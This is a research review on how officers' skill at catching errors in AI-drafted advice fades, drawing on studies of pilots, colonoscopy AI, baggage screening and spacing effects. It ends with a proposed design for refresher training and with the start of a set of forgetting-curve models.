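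The team favors the explanation that people resist misinformation for as long as they remember the lesson. Across all five experiments, memory of the training predicted performance better than motivation did. But the booster results don't fully fit this explanation. Repeating the original video improved people's memory of it slightly more than the explanation-only video did (0.33 standard deviations against 0.27), but hardly helped them judge posts. A short booster game also improved players' memory of the original game but did not significantly improve their ratings. Remembering a lesson may be necessary for using it but isn't sufficient, so a quiz on how language models fail would be a poor substitute for a test with real outputs.

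At 29 days, the effect was 0.48 for people who had reread the climate text after about a week and 0.28 for people who had read it once. The difference was not statistically significant.

Attitudes may fade more slowly than skills, at least on questionnaires. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) had 400 people talk with a language model, either about recognising the limits of their own knowledge or about something unrelated. The humility group's ratings of their own humility rose by 0.46 standard deviations more than the control group's, and the difference was still 0.41 among the 346 people who replied two weeks later. As with trust ratings, though, these ratings may not predict behaviour, since an officer who agrees that their beliefs could be wrong may still fail to check a travel time.

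### Biases, forecasts and health claims

Some other kinds of judgment training have lasted longer. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) tested a computer game and an instructional video about common reasoning errors, such as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The game, which included practice and personal feedback, reduced each bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The video's smallest effect was about 19% at both times. Confirmation bias could easily lead an officer to accept an AI draft that matches their own plan. But the tests asked about biases the training had covered, and didn't require anyone to notice a bias affecting them during other work.

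Korteling and colleagues (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, found only 12 debiasing studies that adequately tested retention after at least two weeks, and just one that tested whether the training helped in a different setting. Most of the 12 used games or videos, and the games usually did better than the videos. The reviewers concluded that there was not enough evidence that such training improves decisions in real life.

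Forecasting tournaments come closer to real work, because participants estimate the chances of actual political events and later learn what happened. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang and colleagues, 2016) covers four years of tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. A training module of less than an hour, with rules such as looking up how often similar events have happened before, made forecasts 6% to 11% more accurate than those of a control group. The forecasters kept making predictions and receiving scores throughout, whereas officers using an AI tool get practice but seldom get scores. The study is therefore evidence about how much the benefit of training fades despite continued practice and scoring.

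The longest delays come from two trials in Uganda that taught people to assess claims about medical treatments. *Verification Learning Theory* notes that both programmes still helped a year later. Nsangi and colleagues (2020) followed up primary school children who had spent a term on the subject, with nine 80-minute lessons, a textbook and exercises. On a multiple-choice test at the end of the programme, these children scored 20 percentage points higher than children at other schools. A year later, when about a third of the children didn't take the test, the difference was still 17 points, even though children at the other schools had improved by about ten points.

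Semakula and colleagues (2020) followed up parents who had listened to a podcast about the same ideas. The parents' advantage over a control group fell from 15.5 points to 6.7 in a year, by which time more than a fifth of the original 675 parents had dropped out. If the loss was steady, the half-loss time for the podcast was somewhat under a year. For the school lessons it was probably well over a year. The children had exercises as well as many more hours of teaching, and they differed in age from the parents, so comparing the trials can't isolate the effect of practice.

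Judging health claims resembles judging AI advice in that learning what to ask helps with more cases than remembering a verdict. *Verification Learning Theory* gives the example of a claim that a sports drink helps adults who rarely exercise, when the only trial was in trained athletes. Someone who remembers the verdict has learned about one drink, but someone who has learned to ask whether the study tested the right people can apply that question to a reading app or a medicine. Likewise, an officer who remembers a particular invented control measure has learned about one error, while an officer who asks where each control measure appears in the division's order can catch new ones. But even a well-remembered rule is useful only if people recognise that it applies, and a multiple-choice question about a doubtful claim makes it fairly obvious that the rule applies.

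### Rules, cues and warnings compared

The Ugandan children, who learned general rules, kept more than 80% of their advantage for a year. The German employees, who had mostly learned specific cues in links and attachments, lost half of theirs in four months. The type of training may explain this difference, but so may the amount, since the children had about twelve hours of lessons and the employees had part of one tutorial. The employees had also practised on examples with feedback, so practice and feedback don't by themselves guarantee retention.

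In the misinformation experiments, the effect of the climate text was still statistically significant after a month, and the effect of the game was not. Maertens and colleagues take this to suggest that specific content is easier to remember than general techniques. But the text had lost more than 60% of its effect by then, and the rest was detectable partly because the climate experiment had nearly three times as many participants. Statistical significance depends partly on the initial size of the effect and the number of people tested, so it is a poor way to compare how fast two skills fade.

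Comparisons within a single experiment are more reliable because people are randomly assigned to each training. Morewedge's game, which included practice and feedback, still had a larger effect than the video after two months. In the booster experiment, another explanation helped people tell posts apart, but another warning didn't. Neither result shows that general rules outlast specific cues, because no experiment here taught them to separate groups with equal time and practice and then tested both groups months later.

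Apart from memory, another reason to teach rules for AI tools is that rules can remain valid when the tool changes. A cue such as an oddly named control measure can become useless when a new version starts inventing more plausible names, but the rule that every control measure must appear in the division's order still applies. Applying the rule takes effort every time, whereas the officer may notice an odd name without any effort.

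## What daily work with automation does to the skill

After a course, most officers return to jobs where they may use an AI tool every day. If daily use gave them practice in overriding the tool, they would hardly need refreshers. Whether it does depends mainly on how often the tool is wrong and how often they find out.

### How often users learn of an error

Suppose an officer gets 40 recommendations a week, 2% of them are wrong, and the officer eventually learns the truth about one wrong recommendation in ten. These figures are only an illustration. The average wait from one corrected error to the next is

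weeks between corrected errors = 1 / (recommendations per week × error rate × share that come to light)

which is 1 / (40 × 0.02 × 0.1), or about 12 weeks. In that time the officer handles some 500 recommendations, of which ten are wrong, and hears about one. The participants in Li and Steyvers's experiment with coloured dots saw about 25 wrong answers, each corrected immediately, in roughly nine minutes. At the officer's rate, that would take six years.

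Halving the error rate to 1% doubles the wait to about 25 weeks. If errors come to light at random, about one officer in eight would go six months without hearing of any at a 2% error rate, and about one in three would at 1%. A better tool therefore gives its users less practice, which can cancel out the improvement. The freshly trained officers in the earlier example miss 20% of wrong advice, while Adams and Baker miss 40% six months later. The fresh officers would let through 0.16 errors a week with a 2% error rate, the same number as Adams and Baker would with a 1% error rate.

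The share of errors an officer finds depends partly on how many recommendations the officer checks. Someone who checked every recommendation properly would find an error about every nine days, and someone who checked a quarter of them would find one about every five weeks. Officers who check more therefore get more practice at finding errors. The habit of checking could also fade quickly, because an officer who skips checks finds fewer errors, which weakens the habit further.

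People can also become less willing to report errors when errors are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, describes experiments in which people detected fewer targets when only 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. Their hits and false alarms both fell, which means they had a higher c, as Baker did. They also looked at fewer objects in each image, which is more like Clark's habit of accepting details without reading them. Daily use of a mostly reliable AI tool could have the same effects.

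### Doing the task and catching the aid's errors

People who work with automation can lose the ability to do the task unaided and the ability to notice when the aid is wrong. The second ability often depends on the first, because people catch errors partly by knowing the job. But an officer who can still estimate travel times may have stopped checking the machine's figures. Studies of long-term automation use mostly measure unaided performance, so they can show only part of the loss.

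Volz (2018), in *Cognitive skill degradation*, interviewed six experienced pilots about planning a flight. They preferred to leave exact calculations to software but made rough estimates themselves to check whether its figures looked reasonable. Calculation and estimation seemed the skills most likely to fade without practice.

Volz then taught students with no flying experience to work out headings, distances and fuel with a circular slide rule. Everyone trained until they got a perfect score on a practice test. After that, 46 students completed five sessions, two weeks apart. All used the slide rule in the first and last sessions, but the groups differed in between.

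| Method in the three middle sessions | Students | Correct in first session | Correct in last session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide rule | 18 | 70% | 50% |
| App, slide rule, app | 12 | 83% | 47% |
| App | 16 | 77% | 37% |

The students who used only the app in the middle sessions lost 40 percentage points, twice as much as those who kept using the slide rule. This suggests that using the app was a poor substitute for manual practice. The evidence is fairly weak, though. The app group started seven points higher, and the 13-point gap in the last session could be due to chance. The experiment also had no group that did nothing for eight weeks, so it can't show whether using the app preserved any skill.

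Even the students who practised by hand got worse after the first session and then stayed level. They never found out which of their answers were wrong, and that may be why they didn't improve.

The amount of thinking people hand over to an aid may matter more than whether they use one. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), 132 people solved puzzles that involved ordering six objects. Some could ask an AI to reveal the correct position of one or three objects. In a later round without AI, people who had asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles placed 4.15 objects correctly on average, compared with 4.99 for people of similar initial ability who hadn't used it. They also took about 50% longer. Lighter users did no worse than non-users of similar initial ability.

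These participants chose how often to ask, so the heavy users may simply have been less motivated. The results from the randomly assigned groups are less worrying, since people offered the more informative hints did about as well afterwards as people with no AI. The experiment lasted about an hour and tested a skill people were still learning. An officer who makes an estimate before looking at the machine's figure may well keep more skill than one who looks straight away, but this experiment can't establish that.

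### Airline pilots

The F-16 pilots in Holt and colleagues' study kept practising the skill they were tested on. Airline pilots fly just as regularly, but automation does much of the flying. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. They averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft.

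The 16 pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, although only two said they ever practised with all the automatic aids off. They did much worse at navigating without the computer that normally tracks the route, and only one completed the task without a significant error. Seven misplaced the point at which a pilot who can't land has to break off the approach, and six then flew the wrong heading. Nearly all the pilots could still operate the older radio equipment, but the more serious mistakes came from losing track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next.

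Casner and colleagues also came close to testing whether people catch an aid's errors. They secretly switched off the warnings that alert a crew to instrument failures, then introduced three faults. For the pilots, this was like using an aid that misses a fault.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
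| Heading indicator was off | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but they had trouble checking the other instruments and acting in time. With the faulty altimeter, 12 of the 16 followed the bad instrument and disregarded the flight director, a display showing which control inputs to make, which could have kept them at the right altitude. In effect, they rejected good advice because they hadn't worked out which source to believe. Testing officers only on whether they notice that a draft looks odd would miss this kind of failure.

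It is harder to say how much skill these pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them before they began flying automated aircraft and there was no comparison group with less automation. Some may never have been good at diagnosing strange faults. An older experiment that Casner and colleagues describe does suggest that thinking skills fade without practice. After four months without flying, pilots kept their hand-eye skills but got significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of position and recognising abnormal situations.

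Pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's recurrent training handled the three faults no better than pilots who had not. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may cover only a few familiar failures. An AI refresher that reused the same invented control measure every year could have the same weakness.

Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots every couple of minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers think that pilots who mentally follow what the automation is doing may keep their skills, while those who leave it to run lose them. If so, daily use could count as practice. But the pilots reported their thoughts on the day of the test, so the correlations may only show that inattentive people fly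 worse.

Gillen (2010) found more serious problems with hand-flying. Thirty airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation, and their performance on all five was below the standard for a US airline transport licence. The two studies' results may differ because Casner and colleagues counted only deviations large enough to matter in operation. Gillen's pilots believed they had kept a high degree of skill, so a unit probably shouldn't rely on frequent users of an AI tool to say when they need a refresher, even though the soldiers recalled for Desert Storm had rated their own skills fairly accurately.

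### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Doctors who perform colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools now mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor examines the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a tool in late 2021. From then on, the clinics used it on some days and not on others. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

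In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If using the AI caused the fall, it had a large effect on unaided performance within three months.

There are good reasons to doubt that it did. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) suggested that this extra workload could explain the drop. The biggest falls were at the two clinics with the highest initial detection rates, which would be expected if their first three months had been unusually good.

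With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower share than they had found without AI before it was introduced. This also suggests that something else had changed, because a loss of unaided skill wouldn't easily explain a drop when the AI was there to point out what doctors missed. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and unaided detection still fell significantly. But they had no data on how long each examination took, which might have shown whether doctors were rushing.

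In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling practice with the AI off. In their reply, the Polish researchers describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for rigorous trials.

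A larger study has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
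|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided performance changed significantly. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so a moderate loss remains possible. The Norwegian study also didn't count the smallest polyps. Any real loss in Poland may have involved mainly these, because the number of advanced adenomas that doctors found per examination there hardly changed.

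Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation for the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the loss may be temporary. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), makes this less convincing, because doctors at one hospital worked both with and without AI for three years and their unaided detection did not decline. However, doctors can improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team says that studies of deskilling differ too much for a definite conclusion.

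Together, the colonoscopy studies give only weak evidence that AI erodes unaided skill within months. None measured how often doctors spotted a growth the AI had missed, or correctly ignored a harmless spot it had marked. Doctors could perform well on days without AI and still miss unmarked growths when using it, because they are waiting for the AI to point them out.

### Planting errors in live work

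Airport screeners had few chances to practice spotting bombs long before AI assistants existed, because a screener can work for years without seeing a real one. Many airports use threat image projection, in which software occasionally inserts a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a real bag. The system records whether the screener spots it and gives feedback. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle to 1964 research on people who monitored radar screens or inspected industrial products. Britain regulates how the method is used for cabin baggage.

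There is little direct evidence that threat image projection improves detection. A brief search found no trial comparing screeners who see inserted threats with screeners who don't. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* says the method could help because it makes threats less rare and gives screeners feedback they seldom get otherwise. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* lists better motivation and vigilance among the benefits, but the company helps run the British system. Some screeners also train on software that adapts to their ability, so an airport's improvement over time may not be due to the inserted threats.

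The method could still provide a lot of practice. If the software planted one error a week among the officer's 40 recommendations and revealed it afterwards, the officer would learn of slightly more than one error a week, up from one every 12 weeks. Errors would remain rare, at about 4% of recommendations. The experiments on rare targets compared 2% with 50%, so they give little reason to expect that this small increase would make officers much more willing to override. The main benefit would probably come from the feedback.

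Planted errors would also let a unit measure skill decay during ordinary work. H is the share of planted errors that officers catch, and F is close to the share of other advice that they override, since nearly all of that advice is right. A unit could then calculate d′ and c without a separate test. It would have to pool results from many officers, because 26 planted errors in six months are too few to score one person reliably. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* likewise recommends combining data, and using a large library of threats that represents what screeners need to find.

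The planted errors also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some inserted images look artificial, which could make the method less effective. Screeners might learn to recognise the insertion instead of the bomb. Similarly, officers could learn to recognise the style of whoever writes the planted errors.

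Planting errors is riskier in a headquarters than at an airport. A fictional bomb exists only on the screener's display, but other people may copy a false travel time into their own plans before anyone reveals that it was planted. The software would have to correct every planted error before a draft left the officer's desk, so an exercise is a safer place to start. As in a course, some of the planted errors should be omissions, such as a deleted risk assessment.

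## Experiments on refresher methods and spacing

Planting errors in live work would refresh the skill a little every week. A unit that can't do this has to take officers away from their work for a separate session, and decide when to hold it and what they should do in it. Psychologists have studied both questions, mostly with facts, school mathematics and simulated machinery. Their experiments did not test how people judge an aid's advice, so some results carry over better than others.

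### Practice, a test or mental rehearsal

In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) taught 240 engineering students to start up a simulated waste-water plant. Training took two hours. A week later, three quarters of the students had a refresher of about half an hour, and a week after that everyone had to start the plant without help.

Some students practised by starting the plant four times with the manual at hand. Others had a single attempt at a test, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them. The rest did symbolic rehearsal, which means going through a task without performing it. They put the steps in order, filled in gaps, looked for errors in a written procedure and then marked their own answers.

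The experiment consisted of three studies with 80 students each. In one, the start-up was a fixed sequence of 13 steps. In another, students had to read two temperatures after those 13 steps and use them to choose the next steps (a contingent sequence). In the third, they had to run a second sequence alongside the first whenever a tank became too full or too empty (parallel sequences). The table shows the share of possible mistakes that students made on their first attempt in the final week, and how many litres of purified gas they produced.

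| Refresher | Fixed sequence | Contingent sequence | Parallel sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 26%, 207 l | 35%, 106 l | 35%, 294 l |
| Test | 39%, 135 l | 60%, 160 l | 48%, 159 l |
| Symbolic rehearsal | 42%, 113 l | 60%, 1 l | 43%, 157 l |
| None | 53%, 83 l | 67%, 19 l | 64%, 44 l |

Without a refresher, students lost most of the skill in two weeks. At the end of training, their output had been 337 litres for the fixed sequence, 396 for the contingent one and 490 for the parallel ones. Comparing these figures with the later output somewhat exaggerates the loss, because they come from each student's best attempt out of four.

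For the fixed and parallel sequences, students who had any refresher made significantly fewer mistakes and produced more gas than those who had none. Practice was not significantly better than the test for the fixed sequence, but it led to much higher output for the parallel sequences, probably because students need practice to divide their attention between two jobs.

The contingent sequence is the closest of the three to judging advice, since students had to interpret a reading before acting. Refreshers helped least on this sequence, and as a group they did not significantly reduce mistakes or increase output compared with no refresher. Students who practiced made significantly fewer mistakes than those who took the test. The students who took the test produced more gas, but with about 20 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

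When Frank and Kluge pooled the three studies, practice led to significantly fewer mistakes than a test. They still suggest that a test may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time. The experiment can't show whether practice is better than testing for the same amount of time, because students who practised had four attempts and a manual, while those who took the test had one attempt.

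Students also had a side task of checking the level of one tank every 50 seconds. In the fixed-sequence study, those without a refresher made an average of 1.9 of the three checks at the end of training. Two weeks later they made only 0.3, compared with 1.2 for students who had practised and 0.9 for those who had taken the test. Symbolic rehearsal didn't help with checking in any of the three studies. Most likely, students who were struggling to remember the main procedure had no attention left for the tank. An officer whose ordinary staff skills are rusty could stop checking an AI tool's output for the same reason, even while remembering that it needs checking.

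### Why answering questions can beat rereading

Research on the testing effect suggests that the cheapest refresher, sending officers the course notes again, is a poor choice. People usually remember material better after retrieving it from memory than after spending the same time restudying it. Murray, Horner and Göbel, in *A Meta-analytic Review of the Effectiveness of Spacing and Retrieval Practice* (2025), cite three earlier meta-analyses that put the advantage at 0.50 to 0.61 standard deviations.

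Their own analysis covers only mathematics, where people have to apply a method as well as remember it. In seven studies, the average advantage of testing over restudying was 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.44. The advantage may be smaller for this kind of skill, or seven studies may be too few to detect it. Frank and Kluge report that some instructional psychologists expect the advantage to be smaller for tasks that change while people perform them.

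The testing effect has two common explanations. One is that people lose access to memories but rarely lose them altogether, and the effort of retrieving a memory makes it easier to retrieve next time. The other is that a test rehearses the mental work people will need later. An officer who has to find an invented control measure in a draft practises noticing it and looking it up, while rereading a list of the ways AI tools fail makes an officer better at recognising the list. The second explanation is the better reason to use tests in training for override decisions, because it doesn't depend on results from vocabulary or history facts applying to those decisions.

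Rereading can look more effective than recall when people are tested immediately. In an experiment by Fazio that Murray and colleagues describe, students who followed worked examples did better on an immediate test of multiplying fractions, but those who had to recall the method did better on a delayed test.

Feedback matters because people can rehearse their mistakes when they take a test without it. Six months after the course, Adams would get 30% of the items wrong in a refresher where half the advice is wrong. Without feedback, Adams would not know which ones and might leave more confident in those answers.

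### Videos, reviews and a short warm-up

Hands-on practice isn't always possible, so some researchers have tested lighter refreshers. In *Decay, Transfer, and the Reacquisition of a Complex Skill* (2007), Arthur, Day and colleagues had 192 people command ships and aircraft in a simulation of modern naval warfare. Participants trained for about 17 hours in total, with ten sessions before an eight-week break and seven after it.

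During the break, one group came back every week to watch a video of about ten minutes. Each video showed someone playing badly, explained what had gone wrong, and then showed how to play well. After the break, this group was no better at the mission they had last practised, but did 0.38 standard deviations better on a harder mission that nobody had played before. The advantage remained at the end of the week's retraining (0.44).

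This is encouraging for AI advice, because officers need to catch errors they haven't seen before. The videos also showed a failure, its consequences and the correct response, as a good lesson on AI errors would. But Arthur, Day and colleagues didn't test videos that showed only good play, so the examples of failure may not be what helped.

Another group could watch the same videos online whenever they liked. The researchers offered bonuses of $75 and $50 for the best scores after the break, but only 22 of the 76 people in this group watched any. Those who did were more confident and keener to learn than the rest, though no more intelligent. Many of the officers who need a refresher would probably skip it if it were optional.

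Military units already hold after-action reviews, in which people discuss what they intended to do, what happened and what they should change. *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance* (Muñoz, Cortéz and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 84 Chilean students learned to escape from a burning building in a computer game. After each of four training sessions, some students spent ten minutes on a review in pairs and the others read unrelated passages. They all played again about 12 weeks later. The reviews made no significant difference to how much skill the students lost or how fast they recovered it.

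That result is weaker evidence about reviews than it seems, because the participants as a whole hadn't lost a significant amount of skill, so the reviews had little loss to prevent. The reviews were also part of the original training, so the experiment doesn't show what a review would do as a refresher months later. Muñoz and colleagues mention an earlier trial with practising anaesthetists, in which a debriefing after a simulated emergency raised scores by a modest 3.5% six to nine months later, while a control group's scores didn't change.

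Muñoz and colleagues also found that the students who felt they had learned the most improved faster in training, but their performance dropped more over the 12 weeks, so self-assessment may be a poor guide to retention. They suggest asking people to recall the lessons of a review in the following months, which would turn the review into a test.

A refresher immediately before a job can be very short. In the oil-rig experiment, teams lost far less over the break if their members first played a mission alone. Arthur, Naber and colleagues found that playing as a team first didn't help individual performance, which fell by about 54 points either way. Team practice presumably didn't help because each member had handled only one of the three roles. A staff exercise could therefore leave an officer out of practice at the checks that colleagues normally do. A sensible way to start the exercise would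 be for each officer to spend ten minutes alone checking every section of a faulty draft order. But the solo mission came just before the team mission, so the experiment doesn't show that its benefit lasts.

Short refreshers also seem feasible at work. *What should I do now?* (Vogel, Conein and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of two in the German chemical industry. In one, 24 trainee technicians practised for emergencies in virtual reality, and afterwards made fewer errors and responded faster. In the other, 45 employees took part in three game-like sessions at work on teamwork skills, and afterwards used those skills more and were more aware of them. These are small field studies, so they are better evidence that people will accept such training than of how long its effects last. *Durch Auffrischung zum Kompetenzerhalt!* (Vogel, Gabriel and Kluge, 2025), a longer account of the project,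 notes that the industry has hardly any refreshers comparable to those in aviation.

### Spreading out the first course

The timing of the original course also affects how soon people need a refresher. The naval simulation study compared ten sessions spread over two weeks, mostly one a day, with the same ten sessions packed into one week. Scores are percentages of the available points and are negative when a player loses more points than they gain.

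| Test | Two-week course | One-week course | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last session before the break | 20.1 | 15.6 | 0.24 |
| Same mission, eight weeks later | 19.0 | 11.0 | 0.46 |
| New mission, same day | −13.6 | −14.6 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| First retraining session | 22.5 | 17.9 | 0.22 (not significant) |
| Last retraining session | 23.7 | 19.2 | 0.26 |
| New mission again | −9.9 | −11.2 | 0.09 (not significant) |

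People who had taken the two-week course kept almost all of their skill on the familiar mission. But the longer course didn't help them with a new one, and its advantage shrank as soon as retraining began. Spreading the retraining over four days instead of two made no difference.

Arthur, Day and colleagues conclude that spreading out a course is worth the trouble if people may have to perform without warning, but may not be if they can retrain first. An officer who has to check a machine-drafted order tonight has no time to retrain first. The result is less certain because the researchers couldn't assign everyone at random, given people's timetables, and because even the one-week group had a night's rest between training days, which would tend to reduce the measured benefit of spacing.

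The weak result on the new mission is the main reason for caution in applying these findings to AI advice. Spacing helped people repeat what they had practised, while the videos helped them handle something unfamiliar. A course that aims to teach both skills might use spaced sessions and show a wide range of failures.

Spacing also helps people learn mathematics, but the effect is smaller. Across 27 studies, Murray and colleagues found that spreading practice over several sessions improved later test scores by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. The advantage was 0.43 when people learned one topic in isolation and 0.24 within a full course, although this difference wasn't statistically significant. They cite an average of 0.80 for learning a foreign language, so results from vocabulary probably overstate how much spacing would help with a more complicated skill. They also wanted to find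 out whether spacing out tests works better than doing them all at once, but there were too few studies in mathematics to tell.

The benefit of spacing can take weeks to appear. Rohrer and Taylor (2006), in *The Effects of Overlearning and Distributed Practise on the Retention of Mathematics Knowledge*, had students solve ten problems of one type in a single session or split across two sessions a week apart. The two groups did equally well on a test one week later, but after four weeks the spaced group did much better.

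### Extra practice on the same day

Spending a spare hour of a course on more of the same exercises may do little for retention. Practice that continues after people can already do the task is called overlearning. In Rohrer and Taylor's second experiment, students who solved nine problems in one session did no better one or four weeks later than students who solved three. In the artillery study behind the Army's ten questions, two extra correct repetitions made little lasting difference.

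Overlearning seems to help with some physical procedures. Schendel and Hagman (1982), in *On Sustaining Procedural Skills Over a Prolonged Retention Interval*, taught Army reservists to take apart and reassemble a machine gun. Some kept practising in the first session until they had done twice as many trials as they needed. Others did the extra trials as a refresher halfway through an eight-week break. Both groups did better at the end than reservists with no extra practice, and the early extra practice worked at least as well as the refresher. Early practice is also easier to organise because trainees don't have to come back for a refresher.

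Extra practice on judging AI advice would rarely be overlearning in this sense. The freshly trained officers in the earlier example still miss one error in five, so they have plenty left to learn. The experiments on spacing favour giving them the extra hour a week later rather than on the same day.

### When the next session should come

A refresher the day after a course would be largely wasted because people still remember most of it, but after a year they may have forgotten so much that they need the course again. *Spacing Effects in Learning* (Cepeda and colleagues, 2008) is the best-known attempt to find the ideal gap between learning and review. More than 1,350 people learned obscure facts, reviewed them up to three and a half months later, and took a final test up to a year after the review.

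For any given final test, longer gaps helped up to a point and then slowly began to hurt. The best gap grew with the time between the review and the test, but less than proportionally. For a test one week after the review, it was about 20% to 40% of that week, or one and a half to three days. For a test a year after the review, it was only about 5% to 10% of the year, or roughly two and a half to five weeks.

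Applied literally, this estimate would put the first refresher about a month after a course whose lessons have to last a further year. Reviewing much too early hurt recall more than reviewing somewhat too late, so a unit that can't manage exactly a month should err towards waiting longer. The estimate has two serious limits for override decisions. It comes from experiments on remembering facts, so it might apply to the list of ways an AI tool fails but not to the habit of checking. Participants were also tested on one particular day, whereas a commander needs officers who can catch an error on any day of the year, and the best gap for a test at twelve months doesn't guarantee adequate performance at month six.

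After the first refresher, a unit could space the rest equally or make each gap longer than the last. The case for longer gaps is that people forget fastest at first and can go longer between sessions as the memory gets stronger. Latimier and colleagues (2021), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Benefit of Spacing out Retrieval Practice Episodes on Retention*, found almost no average difference between the two schedules. The studies they reviewed also mostly used words and facts.

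A unit can therefore choose whichever schedule is easier to run. But expanding intervals have a practical advantage if officers leave the course with important gaps in their skill, as the Dutch soldiers did in combat lifesaving, because an early session can fix those gaps before they need the skill.

### What a refresher on override decisions could look like

An officer might get a set of short extracts from machine-drafted orders, along with the source documents. The officer decides whether to accept or override each extract, records the reason, and only then sees the right answer. Having to decide first makes the exercise a test, because an officer who saw the answer straight away would only be reading about errors.

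The first few extracts should come without feedback, to measure the loss before relearning begins. The officer can get feedback on these after answering them all, and then after each later extract.

The cases should be new, so that officers can't rely on remembering last year's errors. The errors should also come in mixed order, with missing sections, wrong figures and invented names among correct extracts. Murray and colleagues cite an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations from mixing types of mathematics problem instead of practising one type at a time. Mixing gives people practice at recognising which kind of problem they face, which an officer with a faulty draft also has to do.

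How much of the advice should be right is harder to decide. If officers adjust their threshold to get the best results in the exercise, signal detection theory gives the criterion they should end up with:

best c = ln[(share right × cost of a needless override) / (share wrong × cost of a missed error)] / d′

The table shows how officers with a d′ of 2.12 would handle a real order with a hundred details, ten of them wrong, if the exercise counted both kinds of mistake equally and they kept the threshold they had learned from it.

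| Share of wrong advice in the refresher | Best c in the refresher | Errors caught in the real order | Right details rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.04 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 90 |
| 50% | 0 | 9 of 10 | 13 of 90 |
| 90% | −1.04 | 10 of 10 | 44 of 90 |

A refresher made up almost entirely of errors would teach officers to reject nearly half of the correct details. The all-phishing examples in the German study may have had a similar effect. A refresher with a fully realistic share of errors would teach officers to let half of the errors through, because a missed error counts no more than a needless override in the exercise.

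In a headquarters, a missed error usually does far more harm than a needless override. If it counts five times as much, the best threshold (c) when a realistic 10% of the advice is wrong is 0.28, close to the freshly trained officers' 0.22. An instructor could therefore keep the realistic share of errors and take off five points for a missed error and one for a needless override. The formula assumes that people adjust their threshold perfectly, which they don't, but the direction of the effect is plausible given how baggage screeners respond to rare targets.

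A realistic share of wrong advice also slows practice. At 10%, officers would have to judge 200 extracts to see 20 errors, compared with 40 if half were wrong. One compromise is to begin with a block in which half the advice is wrong, so that officers get enough practice at telling right from wrong, and finish with a block at the realistic share. The instructor should tell officers when the share changes. Otherwise they may carry the threshold they used in the first block into the second, and then into their work.

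## Calculating a refresher interval from models of forgetting

Suppose a commander wants to hold a refresher before officers have lost more than a fifth of what their course taught them. The date depends on the shape of the forgetting curve as well as the half-loss time, which gives only one point on that curve. Researchers don't agree about the shape.

### Three curves through one point

Let R be the share of the gain that remains after t months. Suppose half has gone after 6.5 months, the figure Tatel and Ackerman calculated for accuracy in motor skills. Three common curves pass through that point:

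linear: R = 1 − t / 13

exponential: R = 0.5^(t / 6.5)

power: R = (1 + t)^−0.344

On the linear curve, people lose the same amount every month. On the exponential curve, they lose the same proportion of what is left each month, here about 10%. On the power curve, they lose a lot at first and then less and less. The power curve's exponent of 0.344 (ln 2 / ln 7.5) makes R equal 0.5 at 6.5 months.

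To find when 20% has gone, set R to 0.8 and solve for t.

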